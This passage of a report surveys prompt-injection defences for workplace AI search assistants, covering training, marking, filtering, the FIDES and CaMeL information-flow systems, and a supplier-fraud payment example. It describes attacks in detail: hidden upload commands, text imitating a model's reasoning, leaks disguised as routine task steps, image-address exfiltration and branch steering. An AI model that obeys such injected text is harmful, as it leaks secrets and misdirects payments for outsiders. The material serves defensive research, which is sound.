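The model can detect the added instructions because they contradict ordinary security practice, but a small change to an approval limit would look normal. An operator who wants the assistant to trust a source should therefore name the exact page, specify which kind of instruction the assistant may take from it, and restrict who can edit it.

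The Model Spec describes how OpenAI intends its models to behave, and OpenAI says its production models don't yet fully behave that way. How closely they follow it depends on training and on the software around them.

### Ranking, marking and filtering

Developers can train a model to rank instructions by their source. They show it many conversations in which, for example, a retrieved page contradicts the user, and reward it for doing what the user asked. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) report in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* that such training makes models more resistant to conflicting instructions. But the training requires access to the model's internals, so a company that only rents a model can't do it.

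If the malicious pages in a model's training always ask for secret files, the model can score well by refusing requests for secret files, without learning to distinguish a page's instructions from a user's. It would then have little protection against a page that asks for something else.

Marking leaves the retrieved text in the prompt but shows the model where that text begins and ends. OpenAI advises developers to put such text in a special block for untrusted content or, if that isn't available, in a structured format such as JSON. Some of these formats require "escaping", in which software alters certain characters so that text inside the block can't end it early. The boundary is then clear, but Ahmed and colleagues note that a model may not respect it if it wasn't trained on those particular marks.

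Filtering removes suspicious text before the model receives it, so it can block instructions the model would have followed, but only if the filter recognizes them. According to Ahmed and colleagues, earlier tests found that trained classifiers detected known attacks better than fixed rules did, but did much worse on variations they hadn't encountered. Microsoft's classifier missed the emails in both EchoLeak and ReLeak. Some researchers have tried having a second model paraphrase the input first, but an injected instruction can mislead that model too.

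Ahmed and colleagues combined several methods in a system that screens the user's question, ranks the sources in the prompt and checks the finished answer. In tests with GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B, it cut the success rate of attacks from 71.4% to 11.3%, while the best single layer they compared left it at 38.6%. About one attack in nine still worked, and the system wrongly flagged 4.8% of harmless cases. At that rate, an employee who asks 20 questions a day would get about one false alarm a day.

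### Source or style?

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that training and marking fall short because a model judges where text came from largely by its style, even when the marks around it show a different source.

A chat model receives its prompt in sections, with separate roles for the system's instructions, the user's message, the model's own reasoning, its answers, and the results of its tools. Software adds the marks that separate the sections, so an outsider who writes a web page normally can't change the role of his text, though he can choose its style.

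To find out which of the two the model relies on, the researchers built a probe, a simple classifier that reads the numbers with which a model internally represents each token. They took passages of ordinary web text and put each passage, unchanged, into all five roles. They then trained the probe to work out the role from the model's internal state. Because the words were identical in all five versions, the probe could learn only the effect of the marks. For a token *t* with internal state *h*ₜ, it gives scores such as

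Userness(*t*) = P(user | *h*ₜ)

which is the probability, according to the probe, that the model represents the token as part of the user's message.

The researchers then applied the probe to real conversations. In one about gardening, the model's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with correct marks and 83% with no marks. When the researchers marked the entire conversation as the user's message, the reasoning still scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text.

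A repeat of the test used four models and 200 conversations, with users' messages marked as tool results. This is close to what happens when an assistant retrieves an outsider's email. The messages still scored 76% to 88% as user text and never more than 20% as tool output.

If commercial assistants work the same way, organization-wide search is a difficult setting for them. In much of a company's email and chat, people ask each other to do things in the same style an employee uses with her assistant, so style would be a poor way to tell her request from a colleague's or a supplier's.

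The probe's scores also predicted which attacks would work. The researchers gave an agent web pages to summarize and hid in them a command to upload a secret file. They kept the command the same and varied the text around it. Across 1,000 attempts, the command succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest.

A prediction doesn't establish a cause, because the surrounding text might have made the command more persuasive in some other way. Another of their experiments gives better evidence. The researchers took harmful requests and added text in the style of a model's private reasoning, and the models complied 61% of the time. When another model rewrote that text in a different style but kept its argument, the rate dropped to 10%. Absurd justifications worked about as often as plausible ones.

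Ye and colleagues conclude that models resist injections by remembering known attacks, not by recognizing where text came from. This would explain why an ordinary hidden command worked in at most 2% of trials on most of the models they tested, while a version with imitated reasoning worked in 56% to 70%. They also point out that relying on memory can block legitimate requests, since a model that has learned to refuse requests to upload files may also refuse an employee who has a good reason to upload one.

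However, they go too far in saying that the boundary between roles "does not exist" inside the model. Their probe reads only one pattern in the model's internal state. Information about the marks could survive elsewhere in that state, and better training might enable the model to use it. They also probed only four models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the largest commercial models may keep roles apart better. Still, the evidence strongly suggests that style can override the marks, so marking alone is unreliable protection.

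### A trained defence and reworded attacks

In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) measured how much wording matters when an agent has a secret to protect. They gave an agent an invented access token, told it never to send the token anywhere except one trusted address, and then had it summarize a web page. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent leaked the token after reading the malicious page but not after reading a clean version.

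The researchers first put open demands for the token on the page, in ten different versions, and GPT-4o never leaked it. When they instead presented the leak as a routine technical step in the task, GPT-4o leaked the token in 40% of trials overall and in every trial with the two most effective versions.

To test whether the new wording worked by overriding the model's instructions to keep the secret, the researchers removed those instructions. The reworded attacks then succeeded in 38.1% of trials, compared with 31.9% in a run with the instructions in place. The openly worded attacks still failed every time, so the instructions made little difference in either case. The model seems to have followed the reworded text because it mistook it for part of its task. The published rules forbid this confusion of information with instructions.

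Rahman and Kim also tested two defences on a small Llama model. Channel separation puts the web page in a part of the prompt reserved for untrusted input. SecAlign, a published method, trains a model to follow the instruction in the trusted part over any in the data. The reworded attacks succeeded in 21.2% of trials with no defence, 38.8% with channel separation and 32.5% with SecAlign.

SecAlign did work in this setup against a standard injection of the kind it was built to stop. The unprotected model complied in all 20 trials and the SecAlign model in none. That resistance didn't carry over to an agent with tools and a differently worded demand. Rahman and Kim acknowledge that SecAlign's developers trained it for following text instructions, so the agent test was harder than the one it was made for.

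Channel separation may have made the agent less safe, though it would be surprising for a defence to do so. Each result comes from a single run on a few fixed wordings, so the order of the results remains uncertain. Rahman and Kim warn against concluding that the defences did harm, because they say the 17.6-point spread between the results lies within the "≈13-point" difference they once found between two identical runs. But 17.6 is more than 13, and the identical runs actually differed by 13 trials out of 160, which is only about 8 percentage points. Neither defence brought the rate close to zero.

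The researchers got more encouraging results when they asked a separate model only to judge whether a page contained an instruction to disclose or transmit a secret. It flagged all 80 reworded pages and no clean ones. A model that only has to judge a page may do better than one that is summarizing it. But the researchers had told the judging model what kind of attack to look for, so they treat its 100% detection rate as an upper limit.

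Attacks of this kind also weren't easy to invent. Rahman and Kim wrote 13 new versions, expecting some to work, but none did in 130 trials. ChatGPT itself, as opposed to the bare GPT-4o model, leaked nothing in 48 valid trials with similar pages. OpenAI may use a different model, a filter or stricter instructions in ChatGPT, but the test couldn't show which.

### Withholding pages before the model reads them

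If a model can't reliably ignore an instruction in a page, the search system can try to withhold that page. *SearchInject* (Zhou, Jing and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter that runs after the search ranks its results and before the model receives them. Most of the researchers work at Google.

The filter gives each page three scores: its relevance to the question (*r*), its signs of search abuse, such as repeated keywords (*a*), and its resemblance to an instruction (*i*). It combines them into one risk score

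risk = σ(*b* + β₁*r* + β₂*a* + β₃*i* + β₄*ar* + β₅*ir*)

where the software learns *b* and the β weights from examples, and σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. The last two terms let signs of abuse or instructions count differently on a highly relevant page. If the risk is above about 0.974, the system withholds the page and moves the next result up, until it has ten pages.

The researchers tested this on 300 scientific questions, with four types of malicious pages and three search methods. The malicious page got into the top ten in 85% to 94% of cases without the filter, depending on the search method, and in 14% to 16% with it. The filter hardly changed the ranking of genuine pages.

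Combining the scores was important. A filter that used only the signs of search abuse kept out about as many malicious pages as the combined one, but it badly damaged the ranking of genuine pages. A filter that used only the resemblance to instructions let through 42% of the malicious pages. It isn't clear whether the two product terms helped, because the researchers didn't test a version without them.

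The filter's threshold was set to withhold at most 0.5% of harmless results. The rate was 0.498% on the questions used to choose the threshold, but between 0.59% and 0.65% on the test questions. Meeting the limit during tuning therefore didn't guarantee meeting it on new material. Some overshoot was likely, because the chosen threshold left almost no margin below the limit.

A rate of 0.6% looks small, but it applies to each result. If a search passes ten results to the model and the errors fall evenly, the filter would wrongly remove at least one from about 6% of searches:

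1 − 0.994¹⁰ ≈ 0.058

A filter's errors probably wouldn't fall evenly across a company's documents. A payment policy consists mostly of instructions, so a filter might repeatedly withhold the same policy page while its average error rate stayed low. Zhou and colleagues warn that an average can hide such repeated errors against a single publisher.

The study couldn't show that the filter prevents successful attacks. In a follow-up with 104 malicious pages and two small models, the filter blocked 83 of the pages, but the researchers couldn't confirm that either model had followed an instruction even without the filter. Instructions that resembled ordinary questions were also harder to catch, and the filter missed half the pages in one such category.

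The malicious pages were also fixed in advance, and all four types had appeared during development. This can matter a lot, because in Chang and colleagues' earlier retrieval experiment, a filter for unnatural text worked only until the researchers adapted their attack to it.

### Attackers who adapt

Testing a defence against a fixed set of attacks doesn't show how well it works against an attacker who can keep revising the text, as EchoLeak's discoverers could.

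In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues studied attackers who adapt their attacks. Ye and colleagues cite this work as evidence that such attackers, whether people or programs, routinely reach success rates close to 100% against models with nearly perfect scores on standard tests. Contestants in Microsoft's LLMail-Inject challenge sent messages to a simulated email assistant with defences in place, and they too could revise their attacks after a failure. This is closer to what an outsider would do to a company's assistant than a fixed list of malicious emails.

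Developers report their own injection tests in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, resisted direct prompt injection better in OpenAI's tests. In a direct injection, the attacker types the instructions into the chat. The result is only weak evidence of how the model handles instructions in an outsider's email that a search retrieves, because there the attacker and the user are different people.

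Ye and colleagues show how quickly a published attack success rate can become outdated. OpenAI had reported that standard attacks got six of its models to answer harmful requests between 0% and 4% of the time. An attack using imitated reasoning raised the rate to between 17% and 52% for the GPT-5 models and to more than 80% for the other three. These requests came from the user, not from a retrieved document, but any test that uses only known attacks could understate the risk in the same way. For organization-wide search, the most useful figure in a system card would be the share of attackers who succeed through retrieved text within a stated number of tries.

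### Many tries at a low rate

The number of tries matters because a low rate per attempt adds up. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A model that resists 99% of attacks sounds safe, yet an attacker with 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of getting through.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
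|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65.1% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Attempts are often not independent, meaning that the result of one changes the chances of the next. Suppose 1% of all possible malicious emails always work and the rest never do. If an attacker picks one at random and sends it to 1,000 employees, the attempts all succeed or all fail, and his chance of success is still 1%. If he sends 1,000 different emails, the formula is much more accurate.

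An attacker can also succeed more often than the formula for independent attempts predicts. Rahman and Kim rewrote one of their effective attacks in five ways, and a randomly chosen version succeeded 52% of the time. If attempts were independent, two tries would succeed 77% of the time and three tries 89%, but the measured rates were 82% and 96%. These rates are consistent with two versions always working, one working 60% of the time and two never working. An attacker who doesn't repeat a version improves his odds with each failure, because he has ruled out a bad one. The exact percentages are weak evidence, though, because they come from only five versions.

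ChatGPT defended successfully all 48 times, but a test this short can't rule out a true failure rate of several percent. If the rate were 5%, the formula gives about a 9% chance of a perfect score on the test, and about a 92% chance that an attacker with 50 independent attempts would succeed at least once.

A company can't use its own records to count an attacker's attempts, because the attacker can make most of them on his own subscription to the same assistant.

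## FIDES and CaMeL: tracking where data came from

An attacker who can keep testing new wordings will probably find one that gets past a given model. In 2025 two research groups proposed defences that assume this will happen. Ordinary software would enforce the trust boundary, so even a model fooled by an injected instruction couldn't carry it out. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, and *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* describes Google DeepMind's CaMeL.

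FIDES and CaMeL both rely on information-flow control, a method computer scientists have studied since the 1970s. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a 2026 article for developers, divides it into three steps. Software labels each piece of data an assistant takes in, passes the labels on to anything made from that data, and checks them before each action.

The second step looks difficult without a reliable record of which passage led to which action. FIDES avoids the need for this record by assuming that everything the model has read influenced whatever it writes, so the output inherits the labels of all that material.

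### Two labels and a rule for combining them

Each passage carries two labels. One lists the people who may read it. The other records whether the company trusts its source, which depends on who could have written or changed the text. (A sensitivity label such as "Confidential" marks how secret an item is, but not who could have written it.)

If the company trusts any text that only its own staff can edit, the five passages from the finance employee's search might have these labels:

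| Passage | Who may read it | Trusted source? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy page in the wiki | All staff | Yes |
| Outdated draft | All staff | Yes |
| Finance-only spreadsheet | Finance staff | Yes |
| Supplier's email | The finance employee and the supplier | No |
| Customer's ticket | All staff and the customer | No |

Suppose an answer draws on *n* passages. Let *R*ᵢ be the set of people who may read passage *i*, and let *t*ᵢ be 1 if its source is trusted and 0 if it isn't. The answer's labels are then

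*R*(answer) = *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂ ∩ … ∩ *R*ₙ

*t*(answer) = min(*t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t*ₙ)

Only people who may read every source may read the answer, and the answer is trusted only if every source is. For the supplier example, this gives:

| Sources of the answer | Permitted readers | Trusted? | Who else may receive it by email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy page | All staff | Yes | Any colleague |
| Policy page and spreadsheet | Finance staff | Yes | Colleagues in finance |
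| Policy page and ticket | All staff | No | Any colleague |
| Supplier's email | The employee and the supplier | No | The supplier |
| Spreadsheet and supplier's email | The employee | No | Nobody |
| All five passages | The employee | No | Nobody |

The assistant can show the finance employee all six answers, since the search returned only passages she is allowed to read. But it can't automatically send anyone else an answer that combines the spreadsheet with the email, because the supplier isn't allowed to read the spreadsheet and the finance director isn't allowed to read her mailbox. So if the assistant finds that the two account numbers differ, it can warn her, but it can't pass the warning on to the director unless she approves.

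The rule also helps when nobody is attacking. If the employee shares a chat that contains an account number from the spreadsheet, the software can tell that only finance staff are allowed to see the number. But labels don't solve aggregation, because the four items about the Denver office would still produce an answer that all staff are allowed to read.

### Which payment steps the rules block

Costa and colleagues describe two basic rules for actions. The first allows information to go only to its permitted readers. This limits what an attacker can steal but doesn't stop them from directing the assistant, so the second allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if everything that influenced it is trusted.

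| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Tell the employee what the payment policy says | Allowed |
| Tell her that the email and the spreadsheet give different account numbers | Allowed |
| Pay the account in the spreadsheet an amount that she typed | Allowed, if the model choosing this step hasn't read the email or the ticket |
| Pay the account in the email | Blocked |
| Copy the email's account number into the spreadsheet | Blocked |

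The second rule would also block most legitimate payments if it applied to every detail, because the amount due comes from the supplier's invoice. The researchers therefore allow different rules for different details. In their example, an assistant may send a message with untrusted content if trusted text determined the recipient. A similar rule for payments could require a trusted account number but let the amount come from the invoice if the employee approves it.

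### How FIDES hides untrusted text

The third step in the table works only if the model that chooses the assistant's actions, called the planner, hasn't read the supplier's email. FIDES arranges this by keeping untrusted text out of the planner's view. If the employee asks the assistant to prepare a payment for the latest invoice, it works as follows:

1. The planner receives her request, which counts as trusted, and searches for the invoice.
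2. Software labels the parts of each result separately. An email's date may be trusted even though its text isn't.
3. If a part is less trusted than what the planner has read so far, the software stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can read the policy page in full, but sees a placeholder where the supplier's message would be.
4. To get the amount due, the planner asks a second model to read the variable. This "quarantined" model has no tools, and its answer goes into another variable that is also untrusted.
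5. The planner requests a payment and names that variable as the amount. The software fills in the number without showing it to the planner.
6. Before the payment tool runs, a program checks the labels against the company's rules and blocks the payment if it breaks one.

The planner may also open a variable and read the text. From then on, the software treats all its decisions as untrusted.

Sometimes the planner needs information from an untrusted email before it can choose the next step. FIDES can then restrict the quarantined model's answer to a fixed format, such as yes or no. If the question is whether the email mentions a new bank account, the answer carries one bit of information, which is too little to contain an instruction. A company may decide to let the planner act on such an answer even though it came from an untrusted email.

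### How CaMeL fixes the plan first

Both systems build on Simon Willison's 2023 idea of separating a planner that never reads outside text from a quarantined model that has no tools. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that the DeepMind researchers found a flaw in his design. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model looks up the address, but instructions that an attacker has written in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The planner then follows the right plan but sends the document to the attacker.

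CaMeL deals with this in four steps:

1. The planner receives only the user's request and writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of the Python language.
2. Separate software runs the program line by line. When a line needs information from an email or a document, the quarantined model extracts it in the required format.
3. The software records where each value came from and who may read it.
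4. Before each tool runs, the software checks these records. It might send an email without asking only if the recipient's address is trusted, for example.

For the supplier's invoice, the program might find the email, extract the amount, look up the account number in the spreadsheet and prepare the payment. If the email also contained instructions to forward the spreadsheet, they would have no effect, because the program has no line that forwards anything.

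*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) explains that FIDES chooses one action at a time, whereas CaMeL writes the full plan in advance. FIDES can therefore adapt to what it learns. If the employee asks the assistant to follow the payment procedure in the wiki, FIDES can read the trusted page and then choose the steps, but CaMeL has to plan before it knows the procedure.

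The same researchers adapted CaMeL to assistants that operate a computer through its screen, where the plan must account for pop-up windows and failed clicks. CaMeL's programs grew from an average of 52 lines to 213, and from about four branches to 40. The adapted system kept at most 57% of the performance of the leading commercial models.

In Google's Chrome browser, a separate Gemini model checks the actions that the main model plans. Google says CaMeL partly inspired this design. But the check still relies on a model's judgement, so it doesn't give the assurance that a fixed rule would.

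### Attacks stopped and tasks completed

Both groups tested their systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives assistants office tasks in simulated applications and hides malicious instructions in the data they read. Costa and colleagues used 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacks.

In the FIDES paper's own tests, 152 attacks succeeded against GPT-4o with no protection. Hiding untrusted text in variables without enforcing any rules reduced this to 21, because the planner could still open the variables. Enforcing the rules stopped every attack, whether or not the text was hidden, so the benefit of hiding text under these rules is that the assistant can complete more of its ordinary work.

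The perfect score partly reflects how the researchers assigned the labels. They marked a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so no attack could come from a source they had wrongly labeled as trusted. The test shows that the rules work when the labels are right, but a company would have to assign labels without knowing where attacks will come from.

The table gives the share of ordinary tasks that OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, completed when there was no attack.

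| Environment | No protection | Rules only | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar and files) | 70.0% | 48.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 82.0% | 75.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 96.2% | 37.5% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 87.6% | 17.1% | 54.3% |
| Average | 84.0% | 44.4% | 60.8% |

FIDES completed 16 percentage points more tasks than an assistant with the rules alone, but 23 points fewer than an unprotected assistant. Costa and colleagues emphasize the first comparison and call the loss of usefulness "modest". The loss was much smaller in the workspace environment, which is most like organization-wide search. Only 5% of the tasks there required the planner to choose its actions based on what it read, compared with more than 40% in banking and Slack.

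The researchers say most of the failures they examined were intended. Many banking tasks, for example, told the assistant to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules forbid. Other failures occurred because the planner mixed up its variables, which better models should do less often. FIDES with rules averaged 50% with GPT-4o and 61% with o1.

CaMeL's results vary much more between tests. Tallam and Miller (2025) report in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that it completed 67% of AgentDojo's tasks. They work for a security company and cite the wrong paper for CaMeL, so this isn't a strong source. *AgentSys* (2026) found that no attack succeeded against CaMeL, but that the system completed only 30% of ordinary tasks. Differences between the underlying models may explain some of this gap.

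*CapLite* (2026), which focuses on small models, reports that 20 of 13,935 attacks on CaMeL succeeded (about 0.14%). These successes may be consistent with CaMeL's guarantee, which covers the actions an assistant takes and where data may go, but not false information within a permitted action.

### What the protection costs

CaMeL is slow because it calls models repeatedly for each task. The table compares it with an unprotected assistant.

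| Test | Measure | No protection | CaMeL | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ToolFence* (2026), with a Qwen model | Time per task | 6.3 seconds | 81.7 seconds | 12.9 |
| *AttriGuard* (2026), with a Gemini model | Time per task | 11.5 seconds | 165.5 seconds | 14.4 |
| *AttriGuard*, with a Llama model | Time per task | 14.2 seconds | 105.4 seconds | 7.4 |
| *CapLite* | Tokens per task | 28,000 | 93,700 | 3.3 |

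Each of these papers promotes a competing defence, so its researchers had little reason to get the best performance from CaMeL. However, the papers all report that CaMeL takes far more time or computation. A finance department could probably wait two minutes for an assistant to prepare a payment, but few employees would wait that long for a search result.

Costa and colleagues didn't measure FIDES's running time. They say they hadn't optimized the system, and that its queries to the quarantined model add delay and use more tokens.

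### Would labels have stopped EchoLeak?

EchoLeak sent private data out through the address of an image in Copilot's answer. FIDES would have hidden the attacker's email from the planner. But if the quarantined model had summarized the email together with internal documents, it could have included the same image address in its summary.

The software would therefore have to check the answer before displaying it. In their basic design, Costa and colleagues treat answers to the user as harmless and check only tool use, though they say a company can add a check on answers. *SPA* (2026), a later system, applies the same rules to displayed text as to tools.

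Microsoft suggests treating a link as a public channel unless it leads to a site on an approved list. The rule for permitted readers would then block an image address that contains private data. But EchoLeak and one of the ReLeak attacks went through Microsoft servers that the browser was allowed to contact. If the approved list included those servers, the data would still get out even with correct labels. It would be safer to treat every automatically loaded image as a public channel, whichever server it comes from.

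Microsoft has so far released FIDES mainly for programmers. In May, Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced an experimental version in Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building AI agents. GitHub Copilot's command-line tool also has experimental support. A prototype can add labels to some tools for workplace data, including Teams, but this does not by itself protect the search in Microsoft 365 Copilot.

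### Broad searches spread the untrusted label

One untrusted passage makes the whole answer untrusted, and organization-wide search retrieves many passages at once. The formula for independent attack attempts also works for independent passages. If a share *u* of them comes from untrusted sources, a search that returns *k* passages includes at least one untrusted passage with probability

1 − (1 − *u*)ᵏ

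Suppose, for illustration, that one passage in ten is untrusted. A search that returns three passages then has a 27% chance of including an untrusted one, and a search that returns ten has a 65% chance. If an employee asks five questions in one chat and each search returns ten passages, the assistant reads 50 passages and the chance rises above 99%. A company that searches its email would probably have a higher share of untrusted passages.

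In Agent Framework, untrusted text that enters the planner's context makes the rest of the session untrusted unless the developer removes that text. The list of permitted readers can also shrink, because the framework combines reader lists by intersection, which can never add anyone.

This matters little if the assistant only answers questions, since an untrusted answer can still appear on the employee's screen. Microsoft advises developers that they may not need FIDES for an assistant without powerful tools, because "the worst case is a wrong answer, not a wrong action". Leaks through images are an exception. The label becomes a serious obstacle when the employee wants the assistant to act on what it found. If the rules block most of her requests, she'll have to approve them one by one and may soon stop reading the approval messages.

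The researchers' main answer to this problem is to hide untrusted text in variables, and another is to search more narrowly. Costa and colleagues suggest telling the planner about the labels and rules so that it can avoid sources it doesn't need. In one of their tests, the planner fetched a list of Slack channels even though the task already named the right one, and the list made the session untrusted for no benefit. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes a planner that predicts which steps would break a rule and plans around them. The planner can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of untrusted data.

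For a question about approval limits, the planner could search only the wiki, not the mailbox or the tickets. This would work well and might give a better answer. But when the employee asks about the supplier's invoice, the search has to include the supplier's email. Asking her to vouch for the email wouldn't help much, because she may not be able to tell that a fraudster wrote it.

A system can also relax the labels after the search. Costa and colleagues mention earlier work that identifies which passages influenced an answer, then regenerates the answer from those passages alone. If the ticket about a different payment had no effect, the new answer wouldn't carry its label. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that developers still need sound rules for when to relax a label, and that existing methods are often too slow for assistants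 that must respond quickly.

### Missing and wrong labels

The guarantee holds only if every source is labelled correctly. Agent Framework treats a tool without labels as trusted and public. If a developer connects a ticket system and forgets to label it, a customer's text counts as trusted, and the rules let it direct the assistant. Microsoft is considering a stricter default that would treat anything unlabelled as untrusted. That would be safer, but in a company with dozens of connectors it would make even more answers untrusted. *APPA* (2026) takes a middle course by keeping a list of sources whose labels are undecided. Software can settle a label later, but only within limits that someone set in advance.

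Existing access lists can supply many of the labels for who may read a document, though an index's copy of those lists may be out of date. Trust labels are harder to assign. GitHub's experimental labels treat files and issues in public projects as untrusted and those in private projects as trusted. A company that applied the same rule to its documents would trust everything in its shared drive, including a false sales report by an employee or a PDF that a colleague downloaded from the web. Tracking could help if the document store kept the labels. Software can mark an account number as untrusted when an assistant copies it from an email into a spreadsheet, but the connection to the email is lost if a person types the number in.

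Costa and colleagues mention that a company could run a document through an injection filter and then mark it as trusted, but they warn that relying on such filters can weaken the guarantee. An attacker who got past the filter would gain more than he does today, because the rules would treat his text as trusted.

Someone also has to write a rule for each tool and keep it up to date. The CaMeL researchers, whom Willison quotes, list "users needing to codify and specify security policies and maintain them" among the system's limitations. Tallam and Miller expect companies with hundreds of tools to end up with inconsistent and duplicated rules.

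### False facts in a correct plan

Neither system tries to determine whether a passage is true. An email can tell the quarantined model to return an empty summary, and FIDES will show the employee that summary. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that FIDES doesn't protect against attacks that only change the text of an answer. They suggest marking such text as untrusted on the screen. This would help, but an employee who sees the mark on most answers will probably learn to ignore it.

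False information can also change which steps the assistant takes, which Foerster and colleagues call "branch steering". If the plan is to pay an invoice only once the goods have arrived, an attacker can trigger the payment without adding a step, by sending an email that causes the quarantined model to report that the goods are there. Restricting the model's answer to yes or no keeps him from passing an instruction through it, but doesn't prevent a false "yes".

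Fixed formats protect even less against the fraudster who sends new bank details. His account number has the right format, so the quarantined model will extract it. Only a rule that the account number must come from a trusted source stops the payment.

In their tests, Costa and colleagues applied a looser rule to payments. It checked whether the decision to pay was trusted but ignored the labels on details such as the account number. Under that rule, FIDES could correctly decide to pay the supplier, take the account number from the fraudster's email without showing it to the planner, and send the money to the fraudster. A company that uses such a system for payments should also check the account number's label.

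The outdated draft causes a different problem, because the company's own staff wrote it and it is correctly labeled as trusted. If the assistant takes the approval limit from the draft, it may prepare a payment without the second signature that the current policy requires, and no rule about who can read the data or where it came from will stop it.
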